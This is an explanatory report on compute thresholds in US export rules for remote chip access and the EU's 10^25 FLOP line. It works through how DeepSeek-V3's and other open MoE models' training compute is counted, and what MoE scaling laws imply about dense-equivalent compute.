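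The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, narrows this gap while still controlling the movement of chips, rather than declaring rentals to be exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. If a data centre begins serving these customers only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau decides each application on its merits.

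A volume is significant above 12 million "aggregate TPP", which the bureau calculates by adding up the TPP of the chips that serve the restricted customers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company would therefore have an aggregate TPP of 500 × 15,830 ≈ 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the sum also covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

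It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. The bureau's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and compute for "companies" in another. If the data centre rents 500 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 23.7 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest, advice that makes most sense if those customers count together. Until the bureau clarifies this, a cautious operator would add up their compute.

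TPP is a rate, so the threshold is most naturally read as a ceiling on the capacity available at one time. However, the bureau has used an annual sum before. According to another Wiley alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let exporters send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year under a licence exception for small shipments. That was about 1,700 H100s. The government never enforced the rule, which set up a worldwide licensing scheme, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

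The dense-only definition of TPP almost certainly applies here too. The rule covers chips in entry 3A090, whose technical notes define TPP and exclude sparse rates, and the bureau expressly referred to those notes in January. A different definition would give one chip two TPPs under the same regulations. Using sparse rates from a data sheet would reduce the number of H100s needed to reach 12 million TPP from about 760 to about 380.

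### Training below the threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models, and describes the restricted level of computing power as suitable for training or running them. (Under a recent executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence".) The licence requirement applies whether or not a company trains models, so one that rents 1,000 H100s only to answer users' questions is also over the threshold. The rule exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social network displays, which the bureau does not consider the same kind of threat.

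Dividing the threshold by 16 bits shows how much arithmetic it permits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 TFLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in BF16

At 40% utilisation, that is 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Reflection's Beam, the MoE model with 23.4 billion active parameters, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain. A company just below the threshold could repeat that pretraining in a little over four months, or in about half that time in FP8 if utilisation stayed the same. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years in BF16. A company can therefore train models of moderate size below the threshold, but it needs a licence or many separate data centres to train a very large one.

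### The two thresholds in chips

The table shows how many chips it takes to reach each threshold. Each chip has a single count for 12 million TPP, but its count for 10^20 operations per second depends on which peak figure is used.

| Chip | 10^20, dense BF16 | 10^20, dense FP8 | 10^20, dense FP4 | 10^20, highest sparse peak | 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | no FP4 | 25,300 | 760 |
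| GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 86 |

The order's wording allowed a fourfold range for the H100 and would allow a 12.5-fold range for Rubin. Excluding sparsity, as the department proposed, would still leave an almost ninefold range for Rubin. Most of the ambiguity for the newest chips therefore comes from precision, which the proposal did not address.

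A sum in TPP avoids both problems because the metric excludes sparse rates and adjusts each chip's figure for precision, so the owner doesn't choose which rate or precision to count. It also works for mixed clusters. A data centre that rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s and 100 GB200s provides 7.9 million plus 4.0 million TPP, just under the limit, whatever format the customer uses.

The drawback of this certainty is that the rating may not match the customer's work. Either 86 Rubins or 760 H100s reach the threshold, but 86 Rubins have only as much dense BF16 throughput as about 350 H100s.

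The thresholds also differ greatly in size. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP for 16-bit operations and 800 million for 8-bit operations, so the remote-access threshold is lower by a factor of 67 to 133. The order's threshold was for collecting information from American companies, whereas the bureau's is for deciding who may supply restricted customers, and a government has reason to set the second kind lower.

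### Networking, utilisation and time

Adding up peak throughput gives the same total for any 760 chips of the same type, however they are connected. Those connections matter a great deal for training, because the chips must constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Biden's order did set a minimum link speed, but the definition of linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster describes it, depends on the connection's purpose rather than its speed. Two sites that share work over a slow connection could therefore count as one, even if they could not train a model together efficiently.

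In the opposite, more troublesome case, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s, or about 11.9 million TPP, from each of ten unlinked data centres. To train one model on all 7,500 chips, the company would have to connect the sites, which might make them count as linked. But it could run a finished model for many users without connecting them, since each site can answer its own share of the requests. The threshold therefore seems better suited to limiting training than use, although the bureau wants to limit both.

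Peak throughput also doesn't account for utilisation. A customer that achieves 50% utilisation gets two and a half times as much work from the same chips as one that achieves 20%, and both count the same. However, an exporter can calculate peak throughput before shipping anything. Utilisation depends on the customer's software, and only the customer and the operator have the records needed to measure it.

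The threshold also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. Renting 1,500 H100s for a week exceeds it, while renting 750 for a year does not, even though the year-long rental performs 26 times as many operations at equal utilisation. A limit on chip-hours would measure the work more directly, but the bureau licenses the movement of chips, and nobody knows at shipment how many hours a customer will use them.

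### Objections from industry and analysts

Two recent deals suggest how low the threshold is. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale, a British cloud company, supplied the chips through a contract with ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary. A B200 has a dense FP4 peak of about 9 PFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. Two thousand of them total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a planned lease to Tencent of about 6,000 GB300s, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra product, in Indonesia. At 60,000 TPP each, they total about 360 million, thirty times the threshold.

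Neither deal is close enough to the threshold for the counting convention to matter. How the chips are used could matter more, because chips used only for a recommender system would be exempt, and ByteDance owns TikTok, which depends on one. TPP is the same whatever the chips are used for, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to tell how they are used.

Smaller operators could reach the threshold with a few racks. NVIDIA puts 72 chips in a rack, so one rack of Rubins has about 10 million TPP and two have about 20 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the rules for adding up sites before the deadline of 19 January 2027. The firm also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable", which is understandable given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. The bureau replies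 that the rule logically extends existing controls, since a Chinese company already needs a licence to buy the same chips. That is a good argument for controlling future rentals, but it does not settle whether earlier rentals were lawful.

Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence. The way the government wrote the rule has also caused some unease. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

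*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 760 H100s, the threshold, draw about one megawatt. If the estimate is right, the chips already in China draw over a thousand times as much power as a cluster at the threshold, and a limit on remote access does not affect them. The bureau addresses smuggling elsewhere in the rule, by requiring licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and threatening penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. The paper also finds that suppliers and investors are already pulling back from business connected with China, so the rule may discourage some deals that fall below 12 million TPP.

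## Counting DeepSeek-V3's training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform while training a model, unlike the ratings in the export rules, which are based on how much the hardware could perform. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because the Chinese company DeepSeek published nearly all the information needed for each counting method when it released the model in December 2024.

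According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this MoE model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, the Chinese-market version of the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper about its hardware, reports that the company used 2,048 chips, so the run lasted about 54 days.

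### Counting from parameters and tokens

The usual formula multiplies parameters by tokens by six. It gives very different answers for active and total parameters:

active: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

total: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 18 times the first, which is more work than the chips could have done. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, 6.0 × 10^25 operations come to about 6,200 TFLOP/s per chip. The tensor cores of an H800, like those of an H100, peak at 1,979 TFLOP/s in dense FP8, and at 3,958 even if one counts skipped multiplications.

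The active parameter count gives the right total because only some of the experts process each token. In each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers, the router sends every token to 8 of the 256 experts it can choose from. An average expert therefore processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. The total work is the same as if 8 experts had each processed all 14.8 trillion. This holds even if the router spreads the tokens unevenly, since each token still goes to 8 experts. The count would be too high only if the software dropped tokens when an expert was full, as some MoE software does, and DeepSeek reports that it dropped none.

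Updating the weights at the end of each training step does involve all 671 billion of them. Zhao and colleagues give a step time of 19.9 seconds at 272.8 billion tokens a day, which works out to 63 million tokens per step. Even at 20 operations per weight, the update takes 1.3 × 10^13 operations, less than a millionth of the 1.6 × 10^19 needed to process the tokens.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its general cost formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This FLOP figure is 12% below the count based on active parameters and far below the count based on total parameters.

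### Counting layer by layer

The figure of 37 billion is itself the result of some choices. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the number of weights in each part of a layer, which is enough to rebuild both totals:

| Part of the model | All weights (billions) | Weights multiplied per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.93 | 0 |
| Attention matrices, 61 layers | 11.41 | 11.41 |
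| Feed-forward networks, 3 dense layers | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Shared experts, 58 layers | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Routed experts, 58 layers | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Output layer | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sum | 671.0 | 36.6 |

The input embedding is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model copies the row it needs without multiplying anything, so Epoch AI assigns this step zero FLOP. The output layer is a table of the same size, but the model multiplies by all of it to score every possible next token. Including the input embedding would bring the active parameter count to 37.6 billion, which rounds to 38 billion. DeepSeek reports 37 billion, so it apparently left the input embedding out.

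The shared expert is a feed-forward network that processes every token alongside the eight experts that the router picks. It counts in full, like any dense part of the model. The routers also count in full, though they make up only 0.3% of the multiplied weights.

How embeddings are counted changes the answer by 2 or 3% for a model of this size, and by more for small models with large vocabularies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, avoids the problem by listing total parameters, parameters without embeddings, and active parameters without embeddings separately. Some models have more than one active count. DeepSeek lists *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with "8B/16B" activated parameters, so anyone using the formula for that model has to decide which number applies to which tokens.

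Training uses six operations per token on each of the 36.6 billion weights, or 220 billion FLOP (220 GFLOP) per token. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 250 GFLOP per token for training on passages of 4,096 tokens. Their figure is higher because it includes the operations attention uses to compare tokens, which the six-operation count omits.

That part can also be worked out from the published design. Attention in DeepSeek-V3 runs in 128 parallel units called heads. To compare a token with an earlier one, each head multiplies two lists of 192 numbers. It then adds a weighted list of 128 numbers to its result. That makes 320 multiply-accumulates, or 640 operations, per head for each pair of tokens. A token looks only at those before it, which on average is half the passage, and the backward pass again costs twice as much as the forward pass:

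128 × 640 × (4,096 ÷ 2) × 61 layers × 3 ≈ 31 × 10^9 FLOP per token

Adding 31 to 220 gives 251, in line with the 250 that Zhao and colleagues report. Over 14.8 trillion tokens it comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% more than the formula gives. (The same table in their paper needs some care for other companies' models. It lists 394 GFLOP per token for a dense model of 72 billion parameters, when the weights alone should take about 430.)

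Counting only half of the comparisons in attention is also a convention. Some training software counts them all, including those between a token and later tokens, although good attention code skips most of those. The full count for DeepSeek-V3 is 281 GFLOP per token and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Zhao and colleagues report the same training run at 385 TFLOP/s per chip with the half count and 432 TFLOP/s with the full count. Like the sparse figures on data sheets, the higher number includes work that the chip can avoid, though the difference here is smaller.

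The rule of thumb in *How To Scale Your Model* underestimates DeepSeek-V3's attention arithmetic. For passages of 4,096 tokens and a width of 7,168, it puts the full table at 7% of the rest of the arithmetic, but the actual figure is 28%. The rule assumes that the heads' lists add up to the model's width, but in DeepSeek-V3 they add up to 24,576 numbers for the comparison and 16,384 for the weighted sum. It also assumes larger feed-forward networks than the nine experts that process each token.

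Attention's share grows with the length of the passage, while the work on the weights stays at 220 GFLOP per token. In DeepSeek-V3 the two are equal at roughly 29,000 tokens. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained the model on passages of up to 128,000 tokens, where attention takes about 980 GFLOP per token and the formula would leave out four-fifths of the work. The omission hardly affects the total, because the long-passage stage took only 119,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at their earlier rate, that stage added at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4.5%. The post-training that followed took another 5,000 chip-hours.

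For long contexts, a model with more active parameters can need less compute per token. DeepSeek's next generation uses a form of attention that needs less compute because it compresses earlier tokens and, in some layers, uses only a selection of them. (DeepSeek calls this "sparse attention", a third use of the word, unrelated to 2:4 pruning or experts.) According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest V4 model needs 27% as many operations as its predecessor, V3.2, to process one token in a context of a million tokens, even though it has more active parameters. DeepSeek states that ratio in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", so it adjusts for precision.

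### Counting from chip-hours

Dividing the formula's count by the chip-hours gives the rate at which each chip worked:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 TFLOP/s

With attention included, the rate is 386. The table gives the utilisation against three of the chip's peaks:

| Peak of the H800 | TFLOP/s | Utilisation, weights only | Utilisation, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 989 | 35% | 39% |
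| Dense FP8 | 1,979 | 17% | 19% |
| Sparse FP8 | 3,958 | 9% | 10% |

Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.94%, measured against the BF16 peak, which matches the top right figure. They also report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. This agreement shows that the token count, the model's design and the chip-hours are consistent with one another, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek disclosed everything, because all the numbers come from the company itself.

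Utilization is usually calculated against the BF16 peak, but DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, which has a higher peak. It kept attention, the routers and the embedding and output layers at higher precision. By the counts above, about 85% of the arithmetic was in FP8. A chip running that mixture at its dense peaks would average about 1,720 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek achieved 22% of that. The sparse peak is irrelevant because nothing suggests that DeepSeek pruned the weights to the 2:4 pattern.

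Now suppose that DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours. An outsider would have to pick a peak and assume a utilisation, perhaps from the usual range of 30–50%:

| Peak used | Estimate at 30% (FLOP) | Estimate at 50% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Dense FP8 (or sparse BF16) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Sparse FP8 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

Only the first row contains the counts of 3.3 and 3.7 × 10^24. The bottom right figure, 1.9 × 10^25, is the mistake to avoid. It comes from knowing that DeepSeek trained in FP8, taking the data sheet's FP8 figure of 3,958 TFLOP/s, and assuming a plausible 50% utilization. The result is nearly six times the count from active parameters and wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two, and the rest comes from assuming 50% utilization when the run achieved 17%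 of the dense FP8 peak.

So even the correct dense FP8 peak leads to an overestimate if the assumed utilisation comes from runs measured against BF16. For example, a comment in the thread *artemium's shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong assumes 1,400 TFLOP/s of dense FP8 for the H800, 2.8 million GPU hours and 40% utilisation. This gives 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.7 times the active count. The comment handles sparsity correctly, and its peak is well below NVIDIA's 1,979 TFLOP/s, which would have given 8.0 × 10^24. An estimate for a model trained in FP8 needs either the FP8 peak with a lower utilisation, closer to 20%, or the BF16 peak with the customary percentage.

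### Operations performed and operations counted

The chips also did arithmetic that none of these counts includes, some of it for an extra module that DeepSeek-V3 trained with. This module predicts one token further ahead, so the model learns from two predictions at each position. It consists of one more MoE layer, a matrix that combines two lists of numbers, and a second use of the output layer. Together these add about 1.6 billion multiplied weights and, with the module's attention, about 10 GFLOP per token. The 250 GFLOP figure appears to leave the module out, since the main model alone accounts for all 250. The module probably also explains why NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives the model 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion.

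Training also repeats some computation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers discard some and recompute them. Recomputing everything would take eight operations per weight per token, a third more than the six in the formula. DeepSeek recomputed only selected parts of V3, mainly steps that take little compute and the matrices that expand attention's compressed lists to full size. Those matrices have 3.3 billion weights across the 61 layers, so a second forward pass through them adds 6.7 GFLOP per token, or under 3%. For V4, DeepSeek again avoided recomputing the most compute-intensive steps.

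Padding is harder to estimate. A tensor core multiplies blocks of fixed size, and the number of tokens that an expert receives rarely fills the last block. With blocks of 128 rows, an expert with 1,000 tokens needs eight blocks, or 1,024 rows, and the 24 empty rows add 2.4% to the work. An expert with 130 tokens needs two blocks, and nearly half the work is wasted. Some software adds more padding by giving every expert the same number of slots, to keep the size of each multiplication constant. If it reserves 25% more slots than the average expert needs and computes them all, the experts do 25% more arithmetic than the formula counts. DeepSeek doesn't publish how much padding V3's training used. The routed experts account for about half of the 250 GFLOP, so each 10% of padding in their batches would add about 5% to the total.

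NVIDIA's engineers list uneven loads among the main inefficiencies of MoE training. When one expert has too many tokens, the chips holding experts with fewer tokens have to wait. This lowers utilisation but, unlike padding, adds no operations.

Weight updates can also add a noticeable amount of compute. DeepSeek trained V4 with the Muon optimiser, which performs a series of matrix multiplications on the corrections to each weight matrix at every step. Unlike the rest of the arithmetic, this work grows with total parameters. Based on the published expert sizes and batch size, each round of multiplications adds a little under 0.1% to the training compute of the largest V4 model, so several rounds add perhaps 0.5% or more. DeepSeek also had some chips repeat the same updates to save memory.

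| What the count includes | GFLOP per token | Pretraining total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Multiplied weights and attention | 250 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus the extra prediction module | 261 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus recomputed attention matrices | 267 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 6 × total parameters | 4,026 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The most inclusive realistic count is about a fifth higher than the quick formula gives with active parameters, or somewhat more with padding. Using total parameters in the formula instead gives fifteen times the inclusive count. An outsider who has only the parameter and token counts can therefore use the formula with active parameters and underestimate the operations performed only slightly.

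These figures cover one successful training run. DeepSeek says its published hours exclude earlier research and test runs on the design and data, and nobody outside the company can count those.

### Epoch AI's rule and its margins of error

For MoE models, Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active experts. For a language model, this is equivalent to using the formula with active parameters. Attention and the other additions are small enough to fall within Epoch's margins of error.

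Those margins are wide. Epoch AI attaches a label to each entry in its database, and each label stands for a range that it expects to contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Range | Applied to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 1.1 × 10^23 to 1.0 × 10^26 |

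A compute estimate is labelled "Confident" if the developer directly reports the model's parameter and token counts. A hardware-based estimate also gets this label if only the utilisation is a guess and the guess is within the usual range. If the precision or the use of tensor cores is also unknown, the label may drop to "Likely".

These ranges indicate how serious each mistake is. Using the dense FP8 peak with 30–50% utilisation overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9, which is just within the "Confident" range. Using the sparse FP8 peak at 50% overstates it by a factor of 5.8, which is outside "Confident" but within "Likely". Counting total parameters overstates it by a factor of 18, which is outside both ranges and too large to attribute to ordinary uncertainty about a model with published specifications.

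Epoch AI's totals include the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer built on, but it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. This rule matters when a developer keeps training one model through several releases.

### Recent open models near 10^25

Many developers of open models publish the three numbers used in the formula. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, gives about 8.2 trillion tokens for pretraining. DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, Flash and Pro, trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens respectively.

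| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Active count (FLOP) | Total count (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 8.2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 |
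| Kimi K2.5, with K2 | 1,000 | 32 | about 30.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 33 |

Every model in the table is below 10^25 FLOP when training compute is counted with active parameters and above it when counted with total parameters. The two counts also rank the models differently. Kimi K2 took slightly less arithmetic to train than DeepSeek-V3, but counting total parameters makes its training compute look about 50% larger.

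Kimi K2.5 is the next closest to 10^25 after DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its position depends on Epoch AI's rule of including earlier training. Counting only the later 15 trillion tokens would halve its compute total to 2.9 × 10^24.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to 10^25 that the formula can't settle which side it is on. The formula gives 294 GFLOP per token, and with 33 trillion tokens the threshold lies at 303. Nine more GFLOP per token are enough to cross it, and the formula leaves out at least that much. Most of V4-Pro's layers alternate between two kinds of attention, one that compresses every 4 earlier tokens into a single entry and one that compresses every 128. Both also look at the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the length at which training began, a token therefore compares itself with about 390 entries per layer on average. With 128 heads that each handle lists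 of 512 numbers, this comes to roughly 19 GFLOP per token over the forward and backward passes. The total is then about 313 GFLOP per token:

313 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

V4-Pro also trains with an extra prediction module like V3's, and some of its training used passages of up to a million tokens, where attention takes more compute. Post-training would add to the total, since DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and then trains a single model to imitate them. DeepSeek has rounded both the 49 billion parameters and the 33 trillion tokens, which could move the result by 2 or 3% in either direction. V4-Pro's chips probably performed slightly more than 10^25 operations, although the standard formula gives slightly fewer when applied to the published numbers.

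Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Neither the announcement by Kimi (2026), the company's product site, nor the model card for *Kimi K3* gives the number of training tokens, but the formula shows how many it would take to reach 10^25:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 × 10^12 tokens

Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about twice that, so Kimi K3's training compute is very likely above 10^25 FLOP when counted by active parameters. Counted by total parameters, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 0.6 trillion tokens.

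## Experiments on what a sparse model gains per operation

Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives the right number of operations for an MoE model such as DeepSeek-V3. But an MoE model may still differ in ability from a dense model trained with the same number of operations, because it has many more weights in which to store what it learns. Several research groups have measured this difference by training hundreds of small models and comparing their loss, or error in predicting text.

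### More inactive experts at the same compute

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models at five compute budgets between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they varied the share of experts that a token does not use, from 0% (a dense model) to 98%. They also varied the model's size and the number of training tokens so that each design could perform at its best.

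At every budget of active-parameter compute, the lowest achievable loss fell steadily as the share of inactive experts rose. The best model also had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same compute could train it on more tokens.

The result changes if total size is fixed, because more sparsity then means fewer active weights. As sparsity increases, loss first falls and then rises. For models of up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense design was best at most compute budgets.

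Abnar and colleagues also checked the formula of six operations per active parameter per token against a fuller count that included attention's comparisons between tokens. The two counts nearly matched at every level of sparsity. The formula therefore counts operations correctly, but how much a model gains from each operation depends on its design.

### A scaling law that includes the number of experts

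Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, put a number on that value. They ran over 280 experiments on models with 1 to 32 experts, of which each token visits one. The largest models had 2.7 billion active or 5 billion total parameters. One equation fits both the dense and the MoE models:

L = a Ê^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

L is the final loss, N the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and Ê an adjusted number of experts. The equation has three terms:

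- The first is the loss due to limited model size. It shrinks as N grows (α = −0.189) and as experts are added (δ = −0.229). Because γ is slightly positive, at 0.0098, extra experts help a large model less than a small one.
- The second is the loss due to limited data. It shrinks as D grows (β = −0.178). Extra experts increase this term when data is short (ω = 0.553), but they also make it fall faster with each added token (ζ = −0.026). MoE models therefore need more data to show their advantage.
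- The constant c, 1.364, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is never fully predictable.

The adjustment to Ê makes each extra expert count for less. Thirty-two experts count as about 30, and 256 would count as about 136. Ê cannot exceed 290, however many experts a model has.

### Converting an MoE run into dense compute

The equation can show how much compute a dense model would need to match a given MoE model. Take an MoE model with 32 experts and 10^22 FLOP of active-parameter compute. According to Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best use of that budget is 12.2 billion active parameters and 136.9 billion tokens. With their coefficients for 32 experts, the predicted loss is:

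16.54 × (12.2 × 10^9)^−0.1557 + 234.7 × (136.9 × 10^9)^−0.2652 + 1.364 ≈ 0.445 + 0.261 + 1.364 = 2.070

The best dense model for the same budget has 18.8 billion parameters and 88.6 billion tokens:

30.36 × (18.8 × 10^9)^−0.1817 + 53.98 × (88.6 × 10^9)^−0.1965 + 1.364 ≈ 0.412 + 0.381 + 1.364 = 2.157

More compute can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.364, which is 0.7937 for the dense model and 0.7062 for the MoE model. For dense models with the best split between size and data, this part falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.0944. The dense model therefore needs more compute by a factor of:

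(0.7937 ÷ 0.7062)^(1 ÷ 0.0944) ≈ 3.4

A dense model would need 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP to match the MoE model's 10^22, with about 36 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens. The same calculation gives the multiplier for other cases:

| Experts, one used per token | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
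| 32 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

These multipliers are less precise than they look, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. The equation's predictions of loss were off by up to 0.018 on runs held back for testing, and an error of that size would put the multiplier of 3.4 anywhere between 2.6 and 4.5. The largest run in the experiments used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the last two columns are extrapolations.

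### Where the gains flatten

The Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the multiplier directly. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "efficiency leverage" and defines it as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. The team trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, mostly with budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

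They found that the multiplier depends mainly on the compute budget and on the share of experts that each token uses. The size of the experts matters too: many small experts work better than a few large ones, up to a point. At the best size they found, their fitted law reduces to:

multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^−p, where p = 0.0761 × log₁₀(C) − 1.025

A is the share of experts in use and C is the MoE model's compute. (This form assumes base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for expert size, which reproduce the team's own prediction of just over 7 for A = 3.1% at 10^22 FLOP.)

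| Share of experts in use | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 6.25% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 1.6% | 5.5 | 9.3 | 15.6 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |
| Limit as the share approaches zero | 7.7 | 14.5 | 27.1 |

The constant 0.0163 flattens the curve. At 10^22 FLOP, halving the share from 25% to 12.5% raises the multiplier by 51%, but halving it from 1.6% to 0.8% raises it by only 20%. Once the share falls below about 1.6%, most of the possible gain from adding experts has already been achieved. This roughly agrees with an older finding, cited in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), that the benefit of sparsity declines sharply beyond 256 experts.

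The Ling team tested its law on a larger model, Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, although the dense model used 7.2 times as much compute.

For models that use one expert in 32, the Ling team's law gives a multiplier of 7.2 at 10^22 FLOP, about twice the 3.4 from the joint scaling law. Part of the gap comes from expert size, since the Ling team's law gives 5.3 with larger experts, closer to those in the other study. Ludziejewski and colleagues also dropped some tokens during training when an expert was full, and they expect smaller experts and no dropping to increase the benefit. The multiplier therefore depends on the model's design and training method, and just as much on the dense model it is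 compared with.

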